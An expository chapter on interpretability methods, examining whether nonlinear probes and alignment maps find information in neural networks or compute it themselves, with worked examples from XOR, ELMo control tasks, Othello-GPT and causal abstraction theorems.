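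## Does a nonlinear probe find information or compute it?

The diffusion models in brain decoding could invent content because they were large and had learned a lot about photographs. A probe is much smaller, often with only one or two layers, and it outputs a label instead of a picture. But researchers have argued since about 2019 over whether a probe can also supply the answer it seems to find. Probes are useful for studying this problem because their expressiveness is easy to vary. Researchers can give the same activation to a linear probe and a nonlinear one, and if only the nonlinear probe succeeds, they have to decide whether to credit the target model or the probe.

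### Training and testing a probe

To train a probe, a researcher runs the target model on many inputs, records an activation *h* for each, and pairs it with a known label, such as a word's part of speech. The researcher then adjusts only the probe's weights, not the target model's, to lower the probe's cross-entropy. This is the average of −log₂ *q*, where *q* is the probability the probe gives to the correct label.

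When there are several labels, a linear probe computes softmax(*Wh* + *b*). The matrix *W* has one row for each label, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The usual nonlinear probe adds a hidden layer and computes softmax(*W*₂ ReLU(*W*₁*h*)). ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Without it, the two matrices would multiply out to a single matrix and the probe would be linear again.

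A probe's score is its accuracy on data kept out of its training. This score is hard to interpret on its own. If 53% of the squares on a game board are empty, a probe can get 53% accuracy at telling whether squares are empty, black or white by always answering "empty". Probes also do fairly well on untrained networks with random weights, since some information about the input survives almost any scrambling.

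### Two bits and their difference

Suppose an activation stores two bits. Bit *a* is 1 if the text is in French, and bit *b* is 1 if the text is a question. A researcher trains a probe to predict the XOR ("exclusive or") of the two bits, which is 1 only if they differ.

| Text | *a* | *b* | Do they differ? | Linear rule: *a* + *b* > 0.5 | ReLU(*a* + *b*) − 2·ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
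| English statement | 0 | 0 | no | no | 0 |
| English question | 0 | 1 | yes | yes | 1 |
| French statement | 1 | 0 | yes | yes | 1 |
| French question | 1 | 1 | no | yes (wrong) | 0 |

A linear probe outputs "yes" when *w*₁*a* + *w*₂*b* + *c* is above zero. To get all four cases right, it would need *c* ≤ 0, *w*₁ + *c* > 0, *w*₂ + *c* > 0 and *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *c* ≤ 0. Adding the two middle conditions gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*c* > 0, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *c* > −*c* ≥ 0, which contradicts the last condition. A linear probe can therefore get at most three of the four cases right. Ordinary training does worse than that if the four cases are equally common, because cross-entropy is then lowest when all the weights are zero and the probe outputs 50% for every text.

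The formula in the last column needs only two hidden units and is correct in all four cases. But the target model may not use the category "French or a question, but not both" and may never have compared the two bits. In that case, the probe rather than the target model computed the answer, even though the activation determines it.

Linear probes can also compute information instead of finding it, though they can compute less than nonlinear probes. A linear probe can pick out French questions with the rule *a* + *b* > 1.5, even if the target model never combined the two bits. If the model has a neuron *n* that is 1 only for French questions, then *a* + *b* − 2*n* equals XOR, so a linear probe can predict XOR too.

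### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can do by itself. Their target model was ELMo, a language model from 2018, and the main task was to label each word in a collection of English sentences with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task they drew a part of speech at random for each word in the vocabulary and gave that label to every occurrence of the word. *Train* might always count as an adverb, for instance. Nothing in ELMo's training could have prepared it for these labels, so a probe can only succeed by recognising each word and memorising its label. They then defined

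selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

and argued that a good probe should have high accuracy and high selectivity.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

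The large nonlinear probes were hardly better than the linear one at predicting parts of speech, but far better at memorising nonsense labels. Dropout, a popular method that restrains a probe by switching off random units during training, mostly failed to raise selectivity. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised it with almost no loss of accuracy. Even the linear probe, which people regarded as safe, memorised a lot, scoring 71.2% on the nonsense labels.

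On a harder task, predicting which other word each word depends on grammatically, a probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3%, against 89.0% for a probe without one. But the probe with the hidden layer scored 93.0% on the control version, where each word always pointed to itself, to the first word or to the last word, so its selectivity was −0.7. The extra 3.3 points on the real task may come from the probe's capacity or from grammatical information that ELMo encodes in a nonlinear way, and we can't tell which from its selectivity.

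The XOR example shows why selectivity can't settle whether a probe found information or computed it. A control task for that example gives each of the four kinds of text a random "yes" or "no". There are 16 ways to do this, and a small nonlinear probe can learn them all, so its selectivity is 100 − 100 = 0. That is a fair warning if the target model never compared the bits, but selectivity would also be zero if the model had compared them and stored the result. A low figure means the probe would have succeeded either way, so it doesn't show that the probe computed the answer itself.

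Selectivity changed how people compared layers. A linear probe is slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity is lower there (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may do better on the first layer only because word identity is easier to read there.

### The information-theoretic reply

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the choice between "the representation encodes it" and "the probe learned it". They took the purpose of probing to be estimating mutual information, the amount by which knowing the activation *R* reduces uncertainty about the label *T*:

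I(*T*; *R*) = H(*T*) − H(*T* | *R*)

Here H(*T*) is the uncertainty about the label in bits, and H(*T* | *R*) is what remains once someone knows the activation. Nobody can compute H(*T* | *R*) directly, but the cross-entropy of any probe, H_q(*T* | *R*), is at least as large. It follows that

I(*T*; *R*) ≥ H(*T*) − H_q(*T* | *R*)

and the better the probe, the closer the right-hand side comes to the true value. On this account a researcher should always use the best probe available, however complex, since a handicapped probe only gives a worse estimate.

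In the XOR example, if the four kinds of text are equally common, the uncertainty about the answer is 1 bit, and knowing *a* and *b* removes all of it. The activation therefore carries 1 bit of information about XOR, which matches the nonlinear probe's estimate. The linear probe outputs 50% for everything, so its cross-entropy is 1 bit and its estimate is zero.

Pimentel and colleagues themselves prove an awkward consequence of this argument. By the data-processing inequality, processing cannot add information, so if the network computes *R* from a sentence *S*, then I(*T*; *R*) ≤ I(*T*; *S*). If no two sentences produce exactly the same activations, which is almost certain with long lists of real numbers, then someone could in principle recover the sentence from the activations. The two quantities are then equal, meaning the activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as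 the sentence did. This would hold even for a network with random weights, as long as it gave different sentences different activations. A perfect probe would therefore measure only how much information sentences carry about their grammar, which doesn't depend on the network.

So the best probe correctly estimates a quantity that hardly helps anyone who wants to understand a particular model. That person needs to know whether the model encodes the information in a form that its later layers can use. Pimentel and colleagues call this "ease of extraction" and treat it as a separate question that nobody had defined properly. Counting a probe's layers doesn't adequately measure ease of extraction, because a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function if the layer is wide enough.

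Their experiments made the need for a definition clearer. They trained strong probes in eleven languages on BERT, a language model from Google, and on fastText, which gives each word one fixed list of numbers regardless of context. The estimated mutual information with parts of speech was higher for BERT in only five languages, and by less than 9%. In several others it was lower for BERT, which should be impossible for the true value, since BERT's activations also identify the word. The probes had too little training data to extract all the information in the activations.

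They also objected to the control tasks. The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, so maximising selectivity means choosing probes that are bad at memorising, although memorising words is an ordinary part of knowing a language. The objection seems right about language but not very relevant to interpretability, where people need to know whether the model or the probe did the memorising.

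### Attempts to measure ease

Most attempts to define ease of extraction date from 2020 and 2021 and concern ELMo and BERT, which are far smaller than today's large models.

Xu and colleagues (2020) defined usable information relative to a family of predictors, as the amount by which access to the activation reduces the lowest cross-entropy that any predictor in the family can achieve. In the XOR example, the usable information is 0 bits for linear probes and 1 bit for probes with one hidden layer. Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase with processing. If the target model's next layer computes XOR and stores the result, the usable information for linear probes rises from 0 bits to 1, which matches the intuition that the model has done some work. However, this definition gives no single answer to how much information an activation contains, because the amount depends on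 the family of probes.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured effort in bits. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels. She wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. They agree on a type of probe and a way to train it. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels uncompressed, using log₂ *K* bits each for *K* possible labels. Both train the same probe on these labels, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next block, where each label takes −log₂ *p* bits if the probe gave it probability *p*. They retrain on all the labels sent so far and repeat, roughly doubling the data each time. If the labels follow a simple pattern in the activations, the probe becomes accurate early and the later labels take few bits each.

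Code length can distinguish cases that accuracy can't. On ELMo's lowest layer, which contains no context, Voita and Titov's probe was more accurate on Hewitt and Liang's random labels (96.3%) than on real parts of speech (93.7%), but the random labels took 302 kilobits to send and the real ones 173. One layer up, the random labels took 515 kilobits and the real ones 96. Voita and Titov also compared trained ELMo with a version whose upper layers had random weights. Accuracy on parts of speech was close, at 97.8% for the trained model and 95.7% for the other, while the code lengths were 192 and 294 kilobits. Changing the size of the probe changed its accuracy but had little effect on code length.

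Description length works well for distinguishing regular labels from arbitrary ones, but less well for distinguishing stored answers from answers that are easy to compute. A probe can learn XOR with two hidden units and a handful of examples, so XOR would get a short code whether or not the target model had ever computed it.

Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, trained many probes on each representation instead of looking for a single best one. They plotted accuracy against complexity and kept only the probes for which no other was both simpler and more accurate. They measured complexity in several ways, including how well a probe could memorise shuffled labels. The curves showed that probes should not be chosen for simplicity or accuracy alone. With the simplest probes, the best representation appears to be one that only identifies each word, without any context,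 while judging by accuracy alone again measures the information in the sentence.

They also blamed the tasks. Looking up each word in a dictionary made from the training data gets 86% of English parts of speech right, so a model's knowledge of context can add little. When they switched to working out the grammatical tree of a whole sentence, the summary score for English (roughly the area under the curve) was 0.57 for BERT and 0.40 for fastText. They warned that every measure of complexity involves a choice, and that someone could tune the measure to favour a particular probe.

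Subnetwork probes add almost nothing to the target model. *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (Cao, Sanh and Rush, 2021) searches for weights in BERT to set to zero so that the remaining network, with a small classifier on the end, does the task. For grammatical trees, the subnetwork scored 86.9 and a nonlinear probe scored 76.7. When BERT's weights were reset to random values, including those for individual words, the scores were 39.8 and 42.8, so the subnetwork's advantage on this task depended on BERT's trained weights. The results for parts of speech were less clear, because the subnetwork scored higher even on the random networks. Deleting weights also changes the target model, so the remaining subnetwork may carry out a computation that BERT itself never performs.

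### A network that plays Othello

The best-known dispute about a nonlinear probe concerns the board game Othello. Two players, one black and one white, take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so its colour depends on much of what has happened since it was placed.

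In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an 8-layer language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The training data contained only lists of squares such as "E3, D3, C5", without the board or the rules. After training, the model's top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, down from 93.29% before training. They then picked one of the four possible opening moves, removed every game that began with it, and trained the model again. The error rate on unseen games was still only 0.02%, so memorised games could not explain the model's accuracy.

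They then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. As a control they trained the same probes on a copy of the network with random weights. The lowest error rates in any layer were:

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on games by expert players | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random legal games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

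If the nonlinear probe had been computing the board from only a record of the moves, it should also have done well on the random network, provided that enough of the record survived there. But on that network it did hardly better than the linear probe. Its accuracy on the trained network therefore depended on Othello-GPT's training, not just on the probe's own computation.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the model used the board. They took a position, picked one square, and changed the activation *x* in small steps until the probe read a different disc there:

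*x* ← *x* − α ∂*L*/∂*x*

where *L* is the probe's loss for the altered board and α sets the size of the step. They did this from the fourth layer onwards and let the model finish. Then they compared its top predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. Over 1,000 positions the predictions contained 0.12 errors on average, compared with 2.68 without the change. In another 1,000 cases the altered board was one that no legal game could reach, and the average was 0.06. The conclusion was that Othello-GPT has an internal board, that the board affects its moves, and that its form is nonlinear "in an essential way".

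The last part was wrong, or at least depended on the labels. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes on the same network to predict whether each disc was "mine" or "yours", where "mine" means the colour of the player to move. The probes reached 99.6% accuracy. With the labels "black" and "white", the best linear probe reached 75.0% and the best nonlinear probe 98.7%.

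This is the XOR example again. Let *m* be 1 if a disc belongs to the player to move, and let *t* be 1 if that player is black. The disc is black exactly when *m* and *t* are equal. If the activation holds *m* and *t* as separate bits, a linear probe can extract no information about the disc's colour from them, but a nonlinear probe can combine them. The scores fit this rather well. About 53% of squares are empty, and a linear probe can identify them. A probe that got those squares right and guessed the colour of the rest at random would score 53 + 47/2 = 76.5%, close to what the linear black-and-white probes achieved.

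Nanda and colleagues repeated the interventions by adding a multiple of the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction to the activation, with no gradient steps. When they flipped a disc this way, the average number of errors was 0.10, about the same as with the nonlinear method. They also found attention heads that attended only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's, which makes sense if the model represents the board in terms of "mine" and "yours".

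The nonlinear probe did find information about the board in the model, and the random network and the interventions gave good reasons to believe this before anyone understood how the model stored it. This supports judging a tool by independent checks. But the probe itself computed part of its answer, combining "mine" with whose turn it was to get "black". The interventions could not reveal this, presumably because changing the activation until the probe's output flipped also changed the underlying "mine" code.

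The linear probe was just as misleading. Its failure seemed to show that the model had no simple code for the board, but it failed because people had chosen labels that reflect how they see a board from the outside. Nanda and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary neuron in a model of physics, whose activation is the square of the distance between two objects. Someone looking for the distance will call the code nonlinear, but it is linear for the squared distance, which is the quantity Newton's law of gravity uses.

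With a linear code, researchers can take the explanation further by tracing which parts of the network its representation of the board comes from. Each layer adds its output to a running total, so any weighted sum of that total can be split into contributions from the individual parts. A nonlinear probe's output doesn't split up this way.

Later work has mostly confirmed the linear code. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes follow-up experiments in which the code appeared even in networks with one layer and one attention head. However, Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, note that shallow networks don't seem to use the board they encode. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still introduces the case by cautioning that the first probes may have computed the board themselves.

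Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, put a number on that caution. Garg worked out how accurately someone could predict the board from the moves without ever simulating a flip, using only facts such as who placed each disc and when. This "floor" was 80% for black and white. The score that matters is then the share of the remaining gap that a probe closes:

*U* = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

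The ceiling is 100% here, because the moves determine the board. Garg's linear probe for black and white scored 74%, which is below the floor. A nonlinear probe scored 89% and closed 45% of the gap. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" scored 99% and closed 92%. (Garg trained on far fewer positions than the original researchers, so the 45% is probably too low.)

### Nonlinear features in language models

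The Othello result encouraged a more general idea, the linear representation hypothesis, that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. If every feature were a direction, nobody would need nonlinear probes, and their extra accuracy would always be a reason for suspicion. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 447 new papers that used the term in 2025, up from 11 in 2023. They distinguish a strong form of the hypothesis, that networks represent all features as directions, from a weak form, that they represent some features that way.

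The strong claim has not held up. Researchers have found that the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week and the months of the year in circles, and that several other models represent the numbers in an addition problem along a spiral. A recurrent network, an older type of language model, encodes the position of a word in concentric shells. No flat boundary can separate an inner shell from one that surrounds it, so a linear probe would miss such a feature, and a nonlinear probe that found it would be credible. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong claim "almost certainly false" for current types of language model, but accepts that directions are a useful approximation for many features.

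A circle is a more awkward case than a shell because a linear probe can score perfectly even though the feature isn't a direction. Suppose a model puts day *d* of the week at the point (cos 2π*d*/7, sin 2π*d*/7). A straight line can separate each day's point from the other six, so a linear probe with seven labels can get every day right. But the days don't run in order along any direction, and moving forward three days means rotating around the circle, not adding a fixed vector.

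The reverse can also happen. A model can store many more features than an activation has entries by letting their directions overlap slightly. Each feature is still linear, but a weighted sum that reads one of them also picks up a little of the others, and a nonlinear decoder may be able to remove this interference. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) treats linear representation and linear access as separate claims for this sort of reason, and proves a gap between what linear and nonlinear decoding can achieve. But even with linear decoding, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, so a model could store a very large number of features using directions alone.

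Lee and colleagues think the weak form is hardly a hypothesis, because no counterexample can refute a claim about "some" features. They want researchers to name the model, the layer, the feature and the data each time. A feature *f* then counts as linearly represented if there are weights *W* and *b* for which the average loss between *Wh* + *b* and *f* stays within a stated tolerance. The claim that the model uses the representation is separate and needs an intervention. Under this definition, the result depends heavily on the choice of feature. In the circle example, the days of the week pass if *f* is one of seven labels, but fail at a tight enough tolerance if *f* is a number from 0 to 6.

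This position is more modest than the ones people defended in 2019 and 2020. Whether a probe is linear no longer settles whether the network or the probe computed the information, and there is no agreed measure of how easily a probe can extract information that would settle it. Researchers can still limit how much the probe could have computed by itself. They need some limit because, by one theorem, a completely unrestricted map can find almost any algorithm in almost any network.

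Garg's floors are the most recent attempt to answer this question, and they apply as stringent a test to linear probes as to nonlinear ones. For published probes on language models, Garg set the floors by training simple predictors on the words and letter sequences of the input, using the probes' own training data but no language model. In terms of mutual information, these predictors have everything the target model had, but they lack the model's knowledge and processing. The gap between their score and the probe's is therefore a fair estimate of what the model contributed.

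Some well-known findings hold up when the probe is compared with a predictor that sees only the text. Linear probes on Llama 2, a family of language models from Meta, predict the coordinates of places around the world with an *R*² (the share of the variation that a predictor accounts for) of 0.88 to 0.91, compared with 0.61 from the spelling of the names alone. Probes trained on true and false statements comparing numbers were 97% accurate on statements about Spanish vocabulary, where the text-only predictor was at chance. Other findings look much weaker. For places within New York City, the probes reached an *R*² of 0.22 and 0.36, depending on the size of the model, and spelling alone gave 0.33, since many of the names contain boroughs or street numbers.

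A text-only baseline can also be so accurate that a probe's score is uninformative. In earlier work, linear probes predicted users' age, gender, education and social class from a chat model's activations with 94% to 98% accuracy. Language models had written the conversations while playing users with those attributes, and a text-only predictor scored 92% to 98% on them. Garg concludes that these scores can neither establish nor rule out that the chat model represents its users.

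## Can a flexible enough mapping find any algorithm in any network?

A probe tests for one property at a time, and a good score doesn't show that the network uses that property. Researchers who want to know how a network reaches its answers have to test a series of steps. The usual framework for this is causal abstraction, in which a network counts as carrying out a proposed algorithm if changing a value inside the algorithm always has the same effect as making the matching change inside the network. To find the matching change, researchers train an alignment map. This raises the same problem as a nonlinear probe, because a flexible enough map can carry out the algorithm itself.

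### Swapping a value between two inputs

The standard example is a task that psychologists use to test abstract reasoning in children and animals. Someone sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. An obvious algorithm first works out whether the first pair matches (*B*₁) and whether the second pair matches (*B*₂). It then answers "yes" if *B*₁ and *B*₂ are equal.

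To test whether a network works this way, a researcher takes two inputs, a base and a source, and works out what the algorithm would output for the base if *B*₁ had the value it has for the source.

| | Objects | *B*₁ | *B*₂ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | circle, circle, star, moon | same | different | no |
| Source | square, triangle, star, star | different | same | no |
| Base with *B*₁ from the source | | different | different | yes |

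Each input gives "no" on its own, but the algorithm predicts "yes" after the swap. The researcher now has to make the same swap in the network, which means finding *B*₁ among the numbers in an activation.

Sometimes this is easy. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a small hand-built network in which each object is a single number. Two neurons in its first layer compute ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) and ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁). Both are zero exactly when the first two objects match, so together they hold *B*₁. Another two neurons hold *B*₂ in the same way. To swap *B*₁, a researcher only has to copy two numbers from one run to the other.

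Networks that learn the task by training usually spread each variable over many neurons. This is why researchers need an alignment map φ, an invertible function that turns an activation *h* into a new list of the same length, with some entries set aside for *B*₁, some for *B*₂ and the rest for neither. The swap then takes four steps:

1. Run the network on both inputs and record the activations *h*_base and *h*_source at one layer.
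2. Compute φ(*h*_base) and φ(*h*_source).
3. Copy the entries for *B*₁ from the second list into the first.
4. Apply φ⁻¹ to the result, put it back into the network in place of *h*_base, and let the network finish.

The score is interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of such swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. Guessing would score about 50% on this task.

Nobody knows φ in advance, so researchers train it. In distributed alignment search, introduced by Atticus Geiger and others, the network's weights stay fixed while training adjusts φ to make the network's answers after swaps match the algorithm's. The original method allowed only rotations, φ(*h*) = *Wh* with *W* an orthogonal matrix. In a network trained on the two-pairs task, no group of neurons corresponded to *B*₁, but a rotation was enough to find *B*₁.

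The definition of causal abstraction does not require φ to be linear, though, and some networks store features in forms that a linear map would miss. It seems natural, then, to allow nonlinear maps as well.

### The theorem

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that causal abstraction becomes empty if φ can be any invertible function. Every algorithm for a task then matches every network that solves the task, under five assumptions:

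1. The possible inputs can be put in a list, even if the list never ends. This is true of texts and digital images.
2. No two inputs give the same activation at any layer.
3. At every layer, each possible answer has some activation that makes the network give it, without a tie.
4. The network is big enough for the algorithm. It has a neuron for each of the algorithm's variables, in the right order, and at least one spare neuron in every layer.
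5. The network solves the task.

These assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, the second holds with probability 1 for transformers (the usual type of language model) with random weights. The third can fail in principle for language models with very large vocabularies, but in practice such models seem able to produce all their outputs.

The proof builds the whole algorithm into φ. It gives each activation that can arise from an input its own serial number, and φ writes that number in every entry of its output. The entry for *B*₁ then identifies the whole input, so it determines whether the first pair matches. If the base has number 42 and the source has number 17, then after the swap the entry for *B*₁ is 17 and all the others are 42. No input produces this mixture, so whoever constructs φ can choose which activation φ⁻¹ turns it into. They can look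 up inputs 17 and 42, run the algorithm by hand, and choose an activation that makes the network give the same answer.

A network's output changes continuously with its activations, so each answer corresponds to a whole region of activations, which contains uncountably many points. There are only countably many possible mixtures, so each mixture can have its own activation that gives the right answer. φ therefore stays invertible, and every swap gives the answer that the algorithm predicts.

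The algorithm runs inside the map, and the network only turns an activation into an answer. With a different algorithm for the same task, the constructor would look up different answers and the score would still be 100%. A nonlinear probe can similarly compute XOR from two stored bits, but here the evidence includes interventions, which people had hoped would rule out such cases.

Interventions did seem to help with Othello-GPT, but Li and colleagues had trained their probe only to read the board, so checking how their edits changed the network's moves was a separate test. An alignment map, by contrast, is trained on the effects of its own swaps, and its final score measures how well it learned those effects.

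### What trained maps can find

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that training can find one. To test how well training works in practice, Sutter and colleagues used reversible neural networks as nonlinear maps and compared them with rotations.

They first tested a small network with three layers of 16 neurons, which solved the two-pairs task more than 99% of the time. With rotations, the score for the algorithm that computes *B*₁ and *B*₂ fell substantially in the third layer, as in earlier work, but with nonlinear maps it was nearly perfect in every layer. A researcher using only rotations might conclude that the network had finished with the two comparisons by the third layer.

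They also tried a version of the network with random weights, and the most complex map still scored over 80%. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because a random network doesn't solve the task. The high score was possible because every scored run included at least one swap, so the network was never scored on an answer it produced without the map.

The second task was closer to ordinary language. The input introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and later breaks off after "Kristi gave it to", where the correct next word is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. The experiment used four models from Pythia, a family of small open language models with published checkpoints from throughout their training. Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned the task.

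With random weights, models of all four sizes aligned perfectly with the algorithm. After full training, the two smaller models still couldn't do the task, yet they also aligned with the algorithm, though with lower scores than with random weights. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the activations of small models become too alike late in training for the map to extract the necessary information. If so, training made the algorithm harder to find in these models, whereas a good test should show the opposite.

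The 410-million-parameter model started to learn the task around step 3,000 of training. A map with eight layers scored almost perfectly at every checkpoint, including the one before training. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect score only later, and rotations came close only when the model was fully trained. The method can fail even with nonlinear maps. Of five more versions of this model, each trained from a different random start, one learned the task but no map aligned with it, probably because the map's training went badly.

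On the smallest random model, the map's loss stayed flat between about steps 4,000 and 6,000 of training and then dropped suddenly. Neural networks often improve abruptly like this when they find a general rule. The map was the only network being trained, which suggests that it was learning the task itself.

The clearest evidence that a flexible map can miss a difference a simple map detects comes from networks whose algorithm was known. Let *P*, *Q* and *R* record whether each of three pairs matches, and let the task be to compute (*P* and *Q*) or (*Q* and *R*). A network could compute the two brackets and combine them, or it could compute *Q* and (*P* or *R*), which gives the same answer for every input. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to store the two brackets in its second layer. A rotation at that layer gave a perfect score for this algorithm and about 75% for the other, but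 with nonlinear maps the difference almost disappeared. They then trained a network to use the other algorithm. The two-bracket algorithm scored about 65% on this network with a rotation, but both algorithms scored perfectly with a nonlinear map.

One algorithm copies the first object unchanged and leaves the rest of the work for the last step. On the two-pairs task, its score stayed near 50% with every map tested. According to the theorem, a perfect map exists for this algorithm too, so Sutter and colleagues looked for the reason these maps failed. They ran 1.28 million inputs through the network ten times and never found two with the same activation, so the network had kept the information about the first object. But it encoded this information in tiny differences between activations. In the third layer, the smallest distance they found between inputs with the same values of *B*₁ and *B*₂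 was about 45 times smaller than the smallest between inputs with different values, whereas in the raw inputs it was only about half as large.

The map could memorise 1,000 training examples, scoring over 99% on them, but when trained on 1.28 million it never scored above 55% even on those. The most likely explanation is that the map was too small to represent the function that the proof requires.

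Geiger and colleagues write that Sutter and colleagues found the interventions "strikingly difficult" to identify, and that the interventions "could not even be learned" with multi-layered reversible networks. This is true of the algorithm that copies the first object, but not in general. The same kind of map learned both of the other algorithms for the two-pairs task, and the one for Juana and Kristi, well enough to work on unseen test data.

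Both accounts can be right about the map in the proof, which is an infinite lookup table that nobody could learn from examples. The maps that succeeded must have learned something more regular. Presumably they computed from the activation whether each pair matched, much as a nonlinear probe would, and then learned which activations make the network output "yes".

### Rocks and walls

Philosophers debated this question about physical objects long before it came up for neural networks. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that, on a simple account of running a program, every ordinary object runs every program. Suppose a rock passes through four different physical states in four seconds, and a program alternates between states A and B. If we call the rock's first and third states "A" and its second and fourth "B", the rock has run the program. In 1992 John Searle argued that by this standard the wall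 behind him was running a word processor.

The usual reply is that the simple account requires too little. A real implementation must also match what the program would have done from a different state. The rock fails this requirement because nothing about it determines what it would have done after a different first state. David Chalmers added in 1996 that the separate parts of a computation must correspond to separate parts of the object, with matching causal relations between them.

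Causal abstraction makes exactly these demands, which is why Geiger and colleagues regard the theorem as a stronger triviality argument than Putnam's or Searle's. The map in the proof gives the right answer to every what-if question and lets a researcher change *B*₁ without changing *B*₂. If the map is flawed, it must be for some other reason.

They illustrate the difficulty with a circuit that stores *B*₁ and the final answer *D* but never computes *B*₂. Since *D* is "yes" exactly when *B*₁ and *B*₂ are equal, anyone can recover *B*₂ by comparing *B*₁ with *D*. This gives an invertible map from (*B*₁, *D*) to (*B*₁, *B*₂), under which the circuit carries out the two-pairs algorithm. But to change *B*₁ while keeping *B*₂ fixed, a researcher must also reverse *D*. The answer then changes as the algorithm predicts, but only because the researcher changed it directly.

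### Whether the explanation carries over to new cases

Geiger and colleagues accept the result. They are willing to say that a network implements an algorithm even if only a contrived map connects the two, because with the map, people still know exactly how to control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that every true claim of this kind explains much.

They think it would be hard to ask for more than such a map if someone wanted to understand only one fixed set of inputs and outputs, in one system at one time. But people nearly always want to know what a system will do on inputs they haven't tried, or after further training. For example, a child may do well on the two-pairs task with shapes and faces. If the child really compares each pair and then compares the results, and can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow, we should expect the child to succeed with arrows too.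 A child who solved the task in some other way might fail with arrows.

An explanation can support such predictions only if new inputs enter the same process, so that arrows end up setting *B*₂ just as faces did. Geiger and colleagues think this is unlikely if the map picks out something foreign to how the system works, and much more likely if it picks out something "native" to it. They cite work by Jing Huang and others, who used only linear maps to locate variables in language models and could then predict the models' behaviour on variants of a task, such as comparing prices in a different currency.

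Sutter and colleagues have a result that fits this well. In their main experiment with names, no sentence appeared in both the training and the test data, but the names themselves did. When they used different names for testing, they could no longer align the random 410-million-parameter model with the algorithm. The trained model still aligned perfectly with a nonlinear map and fairly well with a rotation. (They ran this test at one layer of one model.)

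On this reply, a map's form matters only as a sign of how far its results will generalise. Geiger and colleagues don't require linear maps. They know of no large pretrained language model that stores a variable of this kind nonlinearly, but they expect the right restrictions to vary with the kind of system and task. A nonlinear map that matched how a system worked would be as good as a rotation. This position is close to the output-only view, but with a more demanding test. The experiment with new names supports it, because it showed, without anyone looking inside the map, that the alignment with the random model was spurious.

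It would be an easy mistake, however, to treat a map's success on new inputs as evidence about the network.

In the two-pairs task, the objects were random lists of numbers, so nearly every test input was new. A map still scored over 80% on a network with random weights because it had learned to compare pairs in general. A map failed on the names only because it had not learned to handle names in general, and a larger map with more varied training data might have learned to.

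A safer test is to leave out the map and check the network's own answers on new inputs. If a random network compared the pairs, it would answer correctly, but it doesn't. This test can't distinguish two algorithms that always give the same answers, such as the two ways of combining *P*, *Q* and *R*. Further training might distinguish them if the networks learned new tasks differently, but Sutter and colleagues didn't try this. In their experiments, only the simpler maps distinguished the two.

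That is an advantage of simple maps, but the experiment favoured them. Sutter and colleagues had trained each network to keep its variables in particular neurons, so a simple map was bound to be the right one. A researcher who chooses a linear map for an ordinary network is assuming how that network stores its variables. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge this circularity. In the 410-million-parameter model, the score for rotations rose roughly in step with the model's ability. This inclined them to trust the rotations, but they say they cannot justify that formally.

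So the form of the map matters, because it limits how much the map can contribute by itself. This only partly supports the transparent-tool view, because how expressive a map is differs from how easy it is to understand. A rotation of a thousand numbers can't do much on its own, but nobody can see at a glance what it picks out. The map in the proof is a lookup table, which is about as easy to follow as a tool can be, one line at a time. It could still supply the whole algorithm, although anyone who read a few lines would notice that it had.

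### Restricting and checking the map

Sutter and colleagues advise researchers to choose a map case by case. Researchers who have reason to think the features they want are linear should use linear maps. Others will have to balance the map's accuracy against its complexity, a problem nobody solved for probes. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that more expressive maps raise the risk of finding spurious causal pathways, though linear maps can find them too. It still recommends expressive maps where simple ones fail.

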